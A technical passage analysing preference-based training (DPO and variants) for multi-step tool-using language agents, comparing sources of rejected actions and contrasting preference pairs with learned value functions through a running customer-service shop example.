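The τ-bench result is better evidence. For the 9-billion-parameter model, PPA added only 2.1 points to SFT's score, and the preference stage added another 17.6, bringing it level with an agent trained by GRPO. The expert trajectories and the test tasks both come from τ-bench's public release, and Chen and Yuille describe no split between them, so the agent may have seen some of the test tasks in training. That would inflate the scores, but SFT used the same trajectories and gained far less.

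It is unclear whether the rejected actions caused the gain, because the preference stage also continues SFT through the anchor, which has a much stronger effect than the pairs. Chen and Yuille's simplified analysis assumes one logit per action. With a step size of 1 and a guess that has probability 0.60, the anchor lowers the guess's logit by 0.30 in the first update, while the pair lowers it by 0.004. Length scaling reduces the pair's share further. The experiments lack a control run with the same five rounds of anchor training but no pairs.

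When the anchor was removed instead, the smallest model scored 72.5% on StableToolBench, well below the 83.4% it reached after SFT with PPA, so training on pairs alone seems to have made the agent worse. Without the initial SFT, the score was zero because the agent's output could no longer be parsed.

None of the ablations changes the source of the rejected actions, but two are relevant. Sampling two to four candidates per state worked better than sampling one, and more than four added little. New rounds of sampling helped the smallest model until it began to overfit, but the largest did best after a single round. This suggests that a fixed set of rejected actions loses its usefulness slowly for a capable agent. This may not hold for harder tasks, because the test used StableToolBench, where the largest model had little left to learn.

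Chen and Yuille acknowledge that the method trains only at states in the expert trajectories. If the shop agent exchanges the wrong bottle, it has to deal with an annoyed customer and a changed order. Neither the expert demonstrations nor a generator that works from expert states covers that situation.

### When the whole attempt counts as the mistake

An agent that completes whole attempts does reach such states. For ETO, described in *Trial and Error* (2024), Song, Yin and colleagues had the agent attempt each training task once after SFT. They paired its attempt with the expert's, marked the one with the higher final reward as chosen, and dropped the pair if both succeeded. They repeated the cycle twice on WebShop and ScienceWorld and ran it once on ALFWorld.

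They also tried adding the agent's successful attempts to the SFT data. On the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, this raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only from 53.0 to 54.3, while ETO raised it to 65.0. On WebShop, adding the successes raised the reward from 63.1 to 63.6, and ETO raised it to 67.4. Evidently, the model learned things from the agent's failures that it couldn't learn from more successes.

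The drawback is that a final reward doesn't locate the mistake. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum over its actions,

$$\log \pi(e\mid u)=\sum_{j}\log\pi(a_j\mid s_j),$$

where $e$ is the trajectory and $u$ is the task. If two attempts open with the same actions and observations, those terms cancel in the DPO margin. After the first difference, the loss pushes down every action in the failed attempt. Suppose the shop agent asks for the order number, opens the order, and then exchanges the right bottle without waiting for the customer's "yes". The expert opens the order immediately, so the two attempts differ from the start, and training penalises two reasonable actions along with the bad one.

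Failed attempts often contain useful actions. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) found them even in the failed trajectories of expert models, including steps that recovered from earlier errors. After a mistake, an agent most needs to practise recovery, but training on whole-trajectory pairs can discourage recovery steps because it treats the entire failed attempt as inferior.

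Agents can also learn from failures without preference pairs. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on both successful and failed trajectories and reported better results than with SFT, DPO or PPO.

Chen and Yuille tested ETO on τ-bench, where it scored 28.5% and 32.6% with the two smaller models, well above SFT. With the largest model, it averaged only 20.9%, and the standard deviation across runs was 11.8 points. They attribute this to the variability of whole-trajectory learning. Agentic-DPO scored higher and varied less at every model size, but it also used PPA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing single actions.

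### Pairs from the step where attempts diverge

A compromise is to run whole attempts but pair only the actions where a successful and a failed attempt diverge. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent produced both attempts, so the method needed no expert, but it could not use tasks at which the agent never succeeded.

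To find the step, Tang first searches the successful attempts for a state that resembles the one where the failure occurred. The two states must concern the same customer record or order and the same type of goal, and the facts known in each must overlap by at least 40%. If no state qualifies, Tang compares the failed and successful conversations message by message, using the sender and the first 50 characters, until they differ. Tang keeps a pair found this way only if the benchmark's annotations mark the earlier tool calls in the successful attempt as correct and don't mark the rejected call as correct.

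Matching similar states relaxes the requirement that both actions in a pair belong to the same state. The agent may have chosen the rejected action when it knew different facts, and that action might be sensible in the state it is paired with. The check against annotations in Tang's published algorithm would not catch this because it applies only to the message-by-message method.

The procedure produced just 161 pairs. The agent's average reward was 0.304 at the start and 0.338 after Tang added a planning prompt and a ranking of candidate tool calls based on past successes. DPO then raised it to 0.355, improving results on 28 retail tasks and worsening them on 18. This gain of 0.017 is weak evidence that the agent would do better with new customers, because the pairs came from the benchmark tasks that Tang used for testing and the result is the best of 16 DPO configurations.

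The configurations that showed displacement, where the chosen actions became less probable than under the reference policy, did badly in the benchmark even though they separated chosen from rejected actions by wider margins.

### Changing only the source of the rejected action

A fair comparison would keep the states, chosen actions, number of pairs and loss the same, and vary only whether the rejected actions come from a prompted generator, a weaker model or the agent itself. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an agent that uses tools over several steps.

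The closest study is Chen and colleagues' work on clarifying questions, in which they developed ACT. It covers all three sources on one task, with 50 training conversations about financial tables.

| Training | Choosing to ask or answer | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO, stronger model's reply over weaker model's | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO, prompted negatives | 74.8 | 40.5 |
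| Prompted negatives plus the agent's own mistakes | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| The same, with simulated conversations (full ACT) | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Full ACT improves on SFT by 13.2 points in deciding when to ask. Prompted negatives account for 5.8 of these, and adding the agent's own mistakes brings another 6.6. But ACT samples the agent's mistakes throughout training, so they are more recent than the prompted negatives, and the table can't separate the effect of their source from that of their age. The best result also comes from a mixture of the two, because ACT never drops the generator completely. When the agent makes a mistake, its reply replaces the generator's as the rejected one, but when it does well, its reply becomes the chosen one and the generator's stays rejected.

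The poor result for the weaker model has another likely cause. Both replies in each pair came from Gemini models, so the chosen replies differed from those in the other rows, and nothing ensured that one reply asked a question and the other answered. With 250 conversations, training on these pairs gave a score of 87.7, slightly above SFT at 86.9 and below full ACT at 89.6.

### What a weaker model can supply

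Geng and colleagues studied single answers to prompts and got better results using weaker models to supply the rejected answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, even though the chosen answers were no better than what it already produced. Training on the same chosen answers with SFT lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the two controls suggest it came from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

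They then built 21 sets of pairs from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always preferring the larger model's answer, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and that making the rejected ones worse has limited benefit once the contrast is large enough. Generating extremely bad actions therefore adds little.

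Two of the 21 sets made the model worse. Both used the largest Qwen model's answers as the preferred ones and answers from models with 14 or 32 billion parameters as the rejected ones, although those models were much better than the 8-billion-parameter model in training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught the model to avoid good behaviour. The same could happen if a strong generator writes an otherwise excellent reply with one deliberate flaw, since the agent may learn to avoid the excellent parts too.

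### Is the agent's own output always better?

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared fixed preference data with answers sampled from the model during training. The sampled answers were three times as effective as the fixed data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper proposes that preference training has two stages, in which a model first needs diverse examples to learn what people prefer and later benefits more from high-quality ones. ACT also started from a Zephyr model but did benefit from its own samples, so the base model alone doesn't determine whether such samples help.

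A calculation shows what the source changes in principle. Suppose that in a state $s$ an action $a$ appears as the chosen one with frequency $p^+(a\mid s)$ and as the rejected one with frequency $p^-(a\mid s)$, independently. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{p^+(a\mid s)}{p^-(a\mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the rejected actions come from the reference policy and $\beta=1$, then $p^-$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and only $p^+$ remains, so the ideal result is a perfect imitation of the chosen actions. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also points out this special case.

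A generator's bad actions are distributed differently from the agent's own actions, so the two terms no longer cancel. If experts sometimes ask the customer for the order number, but the generator often writes that question as a bad action, DPO would make the question rarer than it is among experts, and a small $\beta$ would exaggerate the effect. The pairs do not directly constrain an action that appears on neither side, because it has no ratio. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the formula identifies the main risk of each source. A generator can get the frequencies wrong, and a limited number of agent samples can miss an action altogether.

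The plausibility of a mistake may matter more than whether it came from the agent or a separate generator. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible but incorrect answers were much more effective in training than other negatives, and that models trained on them became better at telling right answers from tempting wrong ones. The agent's own mistakes are plausible to it because it chose them, whereas a generator must be prompted or trained to produce plausible mistakes.

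### Real and generated negatives in personalised writing

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared real and generated negatives directly in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, though not on an agent task. The model wrote a book review in the style of a particular Amazon customer, with that customer's real review as the preferred answer. The negatives were either other customers' reviews or text from a language model.

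The results depended on the training method and the measure. With ordinary DPO, real reviews worked better as negatives than generated ones, scoring 0.360 against 0.332 on ROUGE-1. Jin and colleagues' own method picks pairs by how much closer one text is to the real review. With the best version of that method, generated negatives scored higher on ROUGE-1 (0.386 against 0.375) but lower on METEOR (0.299 against 0.344), which also measures overlap with the real review but gives credit for matches in meaning. Jin and colleagues conclude that generated negatives can replace real ones, which is fair for ROUGE but too generous given the METEOR scores.

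The comparison is also weaker evidence about adversarial generators than its labels imply. Another customer's review is a competent review in the wrong style, not a mistake. For ordinary DPO, the generated negatives were samples from the base model, which was not told to produce bad output, so they are closer to on-policy negatives than to deliberate errors.

### Common mistakes and dangerous ones

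Sampling an agent's own mistakes works well when the agent makes them often. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, describes how the model sometimes tried to call tools when it had none. The developers sampled 32 solutions to each of 2,000 maths and science problems and labelled them by correctness and tool use. This gave them about 50,000 preference examples for DPO without needing a second model to imitate the error.

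Sampling the agent's own actions, however, yields few training pairs for rare mistakes. After SFT, the shop agent cancels the order with a probability of 0.001. Chen and Yuille's τ-bench pool contains 3,786 training examples. If all of them were states like this one, four samples at each would include a cancellation in about 15 states. A more probable mistake would usually be chosen as the rejected action instead, leaving perhaps one pair that rejects a cancellation. Yet at that probability, an agent that handled a million such requests would cancel about 1,000 orders.

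A generator can write as many bad actions of a chosen type as the developer wants. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) uses one to train image-handling models to reason safely through simulated tool calls. Gemini 3.0 Pro altered correct examples to produce 3,000 bad ones covering five types of error, such as leaving out an essential call or inventing its content. These examples were used only to train a second model, which then wrote the rejected answers for DPO. This let the developers make sure that the examples covered all five types. It is less clear that the errors resemble the target model's own, as *SaFeR-ToolKit* claims, because the examples began as Gemini's edits rather than the target's attempts.

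However, DPO handles rare actions badly. Lowering the probability of an action that is already unlikely can shift probability to the agent's usual mistake, through the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe. A generator's pairs are therefore riskiest for rare errors, which are also where it has the clearest advantage.

One way around this is to have the generator write situations as well as actions. The agent is much more likely to cancel an order when a customer says "forget it, this is taking too long" than when the customer politely asks for an exchange. The developer can present such situations to the agent, measure the probability of a cancellation, and make pairs only where the agent might choose it. Where a cancellation remains improbable, a rule in the shop's software that blocks cancellations without the customer's explicit "yes" is safer than another round of training.

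## What a preference pair can and cannot replace in a value function

To choose between two actions in the same state, an agent needs only the difference between their Q-values. DPO can learn that difference only if the labels and the environment meet certain conditions, and a generator's pairs do not meet some of them.

In a variant of the shop example, one blue bottle accounts for 60% of sales. An agent that exchanges this bottle without opening the order therefore succeeds 60% of the time, so the guess is worth 0.60. Looking up the order leads to success 95% of the time, but the time and tool use it requires reduce its value by 0.05, to 0.90.

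### Q-values inside a policy

The earlier derivation of DPO dealt with a single choice. An agent makes many choices, so the goal becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the best policy for this goal, with later penalties subtracted. Choosing an action in $s$ is then the single-choice problem again, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward, and the solution has the same form:

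$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The value of the state is $V^*(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is an advantage. For two actions in the same state, $V^*(s)$ is the same and cancels in the subtraction:

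$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a^+)-Q^*(s,a^-).$$

The left-hand side is the DPO margin. In the shop example, suppose the reference policy looks up the order half the time and guesses half the time, and $\beta=0.1$. The best policy multiplies the odds of the look-up by $e^{0.30/0.1}\approx20$, so it looks up the order 95% of the time. The state's value is about 0.84, and the two advantages are +0.06 and −0.24. The margin is 0.30, the difference between the Q-values.

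*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) derives this relationship for single tokens. It absorbs the reference policy's term into $Q^*$, so its formula contains only the log-probability under the best policy. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) keeps the reference policy separate and derives the relationship for agents whose actions are whole steps with tool calls.

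The equation describes the best policy, but DPO finds it only if the labels contain the right information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.30 means that a judge has a 57% chance of preferring the look-up. DPO can therefore recover the 0.30 from many labels only if the judge prefers the guess in the other 43%. A more consistent judge would produce a larger margin for the same two actions, so even the scale of the learned values depends on how noisy the judge is.

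Some evidence suggests that trained models behave as the theory predicts. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, using preferences only between whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios were low on the false details and changed little elsewhere, but this is one of only a handful of examples.

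They also tested the log-ratios as a guide for search, a common use of value functions. In theory, searching with the best value function gives the same result as searching for the most probable text under the best policy. Keeping five partial summaries at a time and extending the most probable ones raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation. Searching more widely made the summaries longer and worse, which suggests the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned values.

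### Luck in whole trajectories

When a pair consists of whole trajectories, the values along the way have to cancel too. If an action fully determines the next state, then $r_t=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting the log-ratio for $Q^*$ and adding up the steps makes every intermediate value appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$\sum_t r_t=V^*(s_1)+\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

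Two attempts at the same task share $s_1$, so $V^*(s_1)$ cancels in the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues assume that both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, that preferences follow total reward, and that the current state and action determine the next state. The last assumption holds for text generation, where each new token is added to the text so far.

Customers are less predictable. When an action can lead to several states, the right-hand side gains another term:

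$$\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

This term measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the outcome was than the agent could have expected. Suppose one attempt guesses and succeeds, earning 1.00 when its expected value was 0.60. Another looks up the order but fails for an unrelated reason, earning −0.05 when its expected value was 0.90. The guess scores 1.05 higher although it was the worse decision by 0.30, and trajectory-level DPO attributes the whole result to the agent's actions.

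Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by working on mathematics, where the agent's code determines the tool's output. Their loss excludes that output and compares only the agent's own steps. It raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same assumption about tool output in software engineering.

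The shop doesn't satisfy this assumption, because the customer's replies vary and even a perfectly reliable database returns an order the agent could not have predicted. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is no larger than four times the square root of its summed variances. For a single 60% guess, this bound allows an error of almost 2, while the true difference is 0.30. For such environments they suggest training a value network to estimate the luck and correct for it in the preference loss, but DPO was supposed to remove the need for a value network.

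### Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) derive a separate normalising term $Z(s)$ for each state along a trajectory. These terms don't cancel between trajectories that visit different states or have different lengths. Lengths often differ because an agent that asks for a missing detail takes more turns than one that makes a tool call immediately. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which trains tool-using dialogue agents on such pairs, therefore gives chosen and rejected trajectories separate lengths.

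Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in the agent's *occupancy measure* instead of changes in its policy at each state. The occupancy measure $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of time the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The solution is $d^*(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Z$ is the same for every state. The total reward of a longer trajectory would still include more copies of $\log Z$, so DMPO divides each trajectory's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors.

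The resulting loss resembles DPO on whole trajectories, but multiplies the log-ratio at step $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ steps by

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T},\qquad t=0,1,\ldots,T-1.$$

DMPO gives earlier steps more weight. In a ten-turn conversation with $\gamma=0.9$, the first turn has a weight of 1, the third 0.71 and the ninth 0.13. This helps if failed attempts tend to end in long stretches of meaningless actions. But if the shop agent opens with a harmless question and then, on turn nine, exchanges the bottle without a "yes", DMPO penalises the question far more than the mistake.

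DMPO does not remove luck either. The ideal occupancy measure would have the agent spend more time in high-reward situations, including conversations in which the guessed bottle turns out to be right, but no policy can change what customers have bought. Shi and colleagues concede that the ideal may be unattainable and call their loss a good approximation. Their further claim that no loss function can rigorously optimise reward in general multi-turn environments is too broad. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, prove a performance guarantee for conversations with random replies, although their loss needs new outcomes from the current agent.

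Shi and colleagues compared the DMPO and DPO losses on rejected trajectories that included repeated actions and meaningless words. Across two models and five test sets, DMPO earned a higher average reward in eight of ten comparisons. Six of the eight gains were below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest difference favoured DPO, which scored 0.474 to DMPO's 0.433 on familiar ALFWorld tasks. DMPO's advantage was clearer when rejected trajectories were long, because DPO's results fell quickly with length while DMPO's stayed steady.

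### Preferences based on regret

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far each action falls short of the best policy, rather than by total reward. Suppose two segments of a conversation both end before the exchange. In one, the agent opens the order, and in the other it repeats a question. Neither segment has earned a reward yet, so a judge who added up rewards would see no difference, but most people would prefer the first. In CPL's model, the probability of preferring a segment rises with the sum of its advantages under the best policy.

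CPL replaces those advantages with log-probabilities, using the same relationship as above but without a reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a version that includes a reference policy. An advantage averages over what might happen next, so the segments don't have to start in the same state, and a judge who follows the model doesn't reward luck. DPO is the special case in which both segments are single actions taken from the same state.

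Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited preferences from a judge who follows the regret model with the expected amount of noise, and if it knows how strongly the judge discounts the future. Someone who can judge by regret must already have a good idea of how each action will turn out, so the judge has to supply the knowledge that a value function would otherwise hold. In their main robotics experiments, CPL learned only a policy, but the preference labels came from a value function, the Q-function of a second agent that reinforcement learning had trained to 100% success.

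### Wrong steps and their advantages

A result by Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, concerns pairs of single steps. Their agent solves maths problems, and an action is the next step of a solution. After SFT, the agent writes the beginning of a solution and the rejected next step. The developer samples the chosen step $a^+$ for the same position according to $\sigma\big(A(s,a^+)-A(s,a^-)\big)$, so steps with higher advantages appear more often. With these pairs, DPO has the same best policy as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which maximises

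$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

over solutions by the SFT agent. The model imitates its own steps, but gives far more weight to the good ones. With $\beta=0.1$, a step whose advantage is 0.30 higher counts 20 times as much.

Pairs from an adversarial generator do not meet these conditions, because the rejected action comes from another model and the chosen action comes from an expert, regardless of its advantage. The theorem therefore supports step-level DPO on the agent's own mistakes much more directly than DPO on mistakes written by the generator.

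The advantages also have to be estimated. Setlur and colleagues sampled eight wrong solutions to each problem and estimated the Q-value of every step by having the model finish the solution from there five times and counting the best attempt. If each wrong solution has six steps, this takes at least 240 completions per problem. The rejected text ended at the first step with the lowest estimate. The chosen text was a complete correct solution, so the pairs only approximated the ones in the theorem.

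The method improved results on two sets of maths problems as much as an eightfold increase in the synthetic data for SFT did. Pairing whole correct and incorrect solutions, without searching for the bad step, did not improve on SFT. Low advantage estimates also marked mistakes that checking the final answer would miss. For example, one correct solution to a problem about saving for a $100 wallet included the pointless calculation 100 × 2 = 200, and this step had a low estimated advantage.

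Training on bad value estimates can reinforce their errors. If the model usually reaches the right answer despite a pointless step, the step gets a high estimate, training makes it more common, and the next estimate is higher still. Setlur and colleagues used no critic, but they still had to estimate values by sampling to choose the preference pairs.

### When the generator's action always loses

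Hejna and colleagues work through a case with one state and two compared actions. If the judge prefers the first action $c_1$ times and the second $c_2$ times, the loss is lowest when

$$\alpha\log\pi(a_1\mid s)-\alpha\log\pi(a_2\mid s)=\log\frac{c_1}{c_2},$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. If the second action never wins, as in a generator's pairs, the right-hand side is infinite.

In the shop, the look-up is worth 0.30 more than the guess and 0.90 more than cancelling the order, which is worth 0.00. A Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the look-up in 57% of the first comparisons and 71% of the second, so the percentages would show which mistake is worse. When a generator writes the inferior action deliberately, both figures are 100%. The gap after training then doesn't measure the difference in value, because it depends on how long the developer trains and how much text the two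 actions share.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes how DPO can overfit to nearly certain preferences at the expense of its penalty for leaving the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that the policy may end up always taking the same action. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits this by replacing the DPO loss with

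$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the gap reaches $1/(2\tau)$, widening it further raises the loss. With $\tau=0.1$, training aims to multiply the odds of the chosen action by about 148. That target is the same for the guess and the cancellation, so IPO keeps the gap finite but still doesn't make it a measure of value.

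The choice of comparison source also matters. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that IPO favours actions that often beat those from this source. If the source only ever cancels orders, the look-up and the guess both win every comparison, so the comparisons provide no basis for preferring one to the other.

Hejna and colleagues also report that CPL scored 48.3 on a simulated walking task with real human preferences, while a method that learned a reward function and then value functions scored 71.6. They suspect that the regret model fitted these preferences poorly, because a single person had labelled them according to rules planned in advance. This explanation is tentative, since CPL did better than the same method on two other datasets and about equally well on a third, within the variation between runs. If it is right, the same problem could affect a generator's labels,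 which also follow a rule written in advance.

### What the pairs leave out

Even correct pairs cover only part of what a value function provides. Suppose the shop agent has learned to prefer the look-up to both the guess and the cancellation, and then the order system goes down. The agent must now choose between a guess worth 0.60 and a cancellation worth 0.00, but no pair compared them. Pairs of two failures, which Jung and colleagues use, can fill this gap if someone ranks the failures.

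A value function can also show when a conversation is going badly. If $V(s)$ falls to 0.10, the shop could transfer the customer to a human. Preference pairs can't provide this warning because $V(s)$ cancels when two actions in the same state are compared. It can't be recovered from the trained model's logits either because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every logit changes the implied values but leaves the policy unchanged.

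Preference pairs also don't rank actions that appear in none of them. Hejna and colleagues add a third action to their example and leave it out of all the comparisons. If the first two actions win equally often, a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. In the shop, the third action might be a refund that nobody wanted. DPO starts from the reference policy, so it wouldn't normally jump there, but its loss would not prevent a gradual drift towards the refund.

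Rafailov and colleagues argue that some movement away from the training data is unavoidable. For actions sampled from the reference policy, the average log-ratio equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative once the policy differs from the reference. If SFT has made the reference policy a good imitation of the expert, the expert's actions must become less probable on average. This explains why chosen actions can lose probability, but it doesn't guarantee that the lost probability moves to useful actions.

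Hejna and colleagues reduce the drift by giving the rejected segment less weight in the loss. The loss then depends on the total probability of the compared actions as well as their ratio, which makes the policy less likely to favour untried actions. An SFT term on the chosen action has a similar effect. Both remedies favour actions because they appear in the data, so an untried action that would work better than the expert's also becomes less likely.

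### A look-up labelled as the mistake

The greatest danger is a pair with the wrong label. Suppose the shop wants shorter conversations. In one of its recorded demonstrations, a hurried employee exchanged the bestseller without opening the order, and it happened to be the right bottle. The developer gives the generator this guess as the good action and asks for a "needlessly slow" alternative. The generator writes `get_order(customer="C17")`, so the pair labels looking up the order as the inferior action.

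The look-up is now the rejected action. It is slower, so the generator has followed its instructions, and the pair passes any check of its format or of whether the two actions differ. But the labels don't depend on what happens to the customer, so the same two actions could have appeared with opposite labels if the developer had supplied the look-up as the good action and asked for a "careless" alternative.

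The table shows the effect of training until the margin is 0.30, starting from even odds with $\beta=0.1$ and a separate logit for each action.

| | Before training | Look-up chosen | Look-up rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the look-up | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Customers who get the right exchange | 78% | 93% | 62% |
| Average value | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.554 |

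The loss falls by the same amount whether training helps or harms the agent, so the developer can't detect a wrong label from the training curve. A value function trained on enough outcomes would correct the error, since 40% of guesses would still fail.

### The price of preventing it

The usual reply is that an expert should supply the chosen action. If the expert looks up the order in this state, the generator has to write something worse than a look-up, such as asking for the order number twice, so the pair is not reversed. This works only if the demonstrations are good, and filtering them by final reward helps only a little. If employees guess in 10% of conversations and the developer keeps only the successful ones, conversations with guesses still make up about 7% of those kept. Someone must also demonstrate or review the right action in every kind of state, and the agent learns to prefer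 the expert's action even where a better one exists.

The developer can instead test both actions. The obvious way is to try each one once, let the agent finish the conversation, and choose the action with the higher return. In the shop this usually gives the wrong answer, assuming the two trials are independent:

| Guess | Look-up | Probability | Guess's return minus look-up's |
|---|---|---|---|
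| Succeeds | Succeeds | 57% | +0.05 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 3% | +1.05 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 38% | −0.95 |
| Fails | Fails | 2% | +0.05 |

The guess wins 62% of these comparisons, mostly by the small penalty for the look-up, and loses the rest by almost a full point. Its average return is 0.30 lower than the look-up's, but DPO uses only wins and losses, so more pairs of this kind would make the policy more confident in the guess.

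REFUEL, a method by Gao and colleagues, keeps the size of the difference. It returns the current agent to a state, samples two replies and lets the agent finish both conversations. The difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the Q-values, and REFUEL trains the corresponding difference in log-ratios to match it. The estimate would still be unbiased if a generator had written one of the replies. With the shop's numbers, the four outcomes average −0.30, which is correct.

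Going back to an earlier state is easy when the state is only text, as Gao and colleagues note, but the shop would also have to restore its database and simulate the customer. The difference in return between one trial of each action is also very noisy. To have only about a 2% chance of ranking the look-up and the guess wrongly, the developer would need around 13 trials of each. Chen and Yuille drew 3,786 training examples from τ-bench, and a pool of that many pairs would require about 98,000 partial conversations. If the actions' average returns differed by 0.10 instead of 0.30, and individual returns varied as much, the developer would need nine times as many.

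The results also depend on which agent finishes the conversations. If a weak agent misreads the order half the time after opening it, the look-up succeeds 47.5% of the time and is worth only 0.425 after its 0.05 penalty, so the guess is better for that agent. Setlur and colleagues count the best of several attempts partly so that their estimates describe a stronger policy than the current one.

Checking the action against the shop's rules takes much less work, and the developer could catch this guess with the rule against invented details, without running a single trial. When the rules allow both actions but one works better, the developer needs returns to tell which. A critic would also train on a set of 98,000 returns from known states and actions.

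## Results against agents trained with value functions

A critic can learn from returns in several ways, and the choice of method can matter as much as having a critic at all. The most useful comparisons between value-based learning and preference pairs train both methods on the same attempts. Two studies do this. In both, the value-based method also uses DPO, and neither study has a generator that writes deliberately bad actions. The closest test of such a generator against a learned critic is Jung and colleagues' comparison of their failure agent with PPO.

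### How critics learn

The simplest approach is *Monte Carlo regression*. The agent finishes an attempt, and training moves the estimate for each state towards the return that followed it by reducing

$$\tfrac12\big(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\big)^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. Every return contains all the luck in the rest of the attempt, so the estimates are noisy. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* looks only one step ahead and lets the critic estimate the rest, which makes $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ the target for $Q(s_t,a_t)$. This reduces the noise, but an error in one state's value spreads to the states before it.

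PPO's advantages start from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

In the first shop example, the opening state was worth 0.61. Looking up the order leads to a state worth 0.90 and earns no immediate reward, so without discounting the surprise is +0.29, the advantage given there. Generalised advantage estimation then adds later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

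As $\lambda$ increases, the estimate depends more on observed rewards and less on the critic. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) adds rewards for individual turns to the same formula, so a shop could give an agent partial credit for opening the order.

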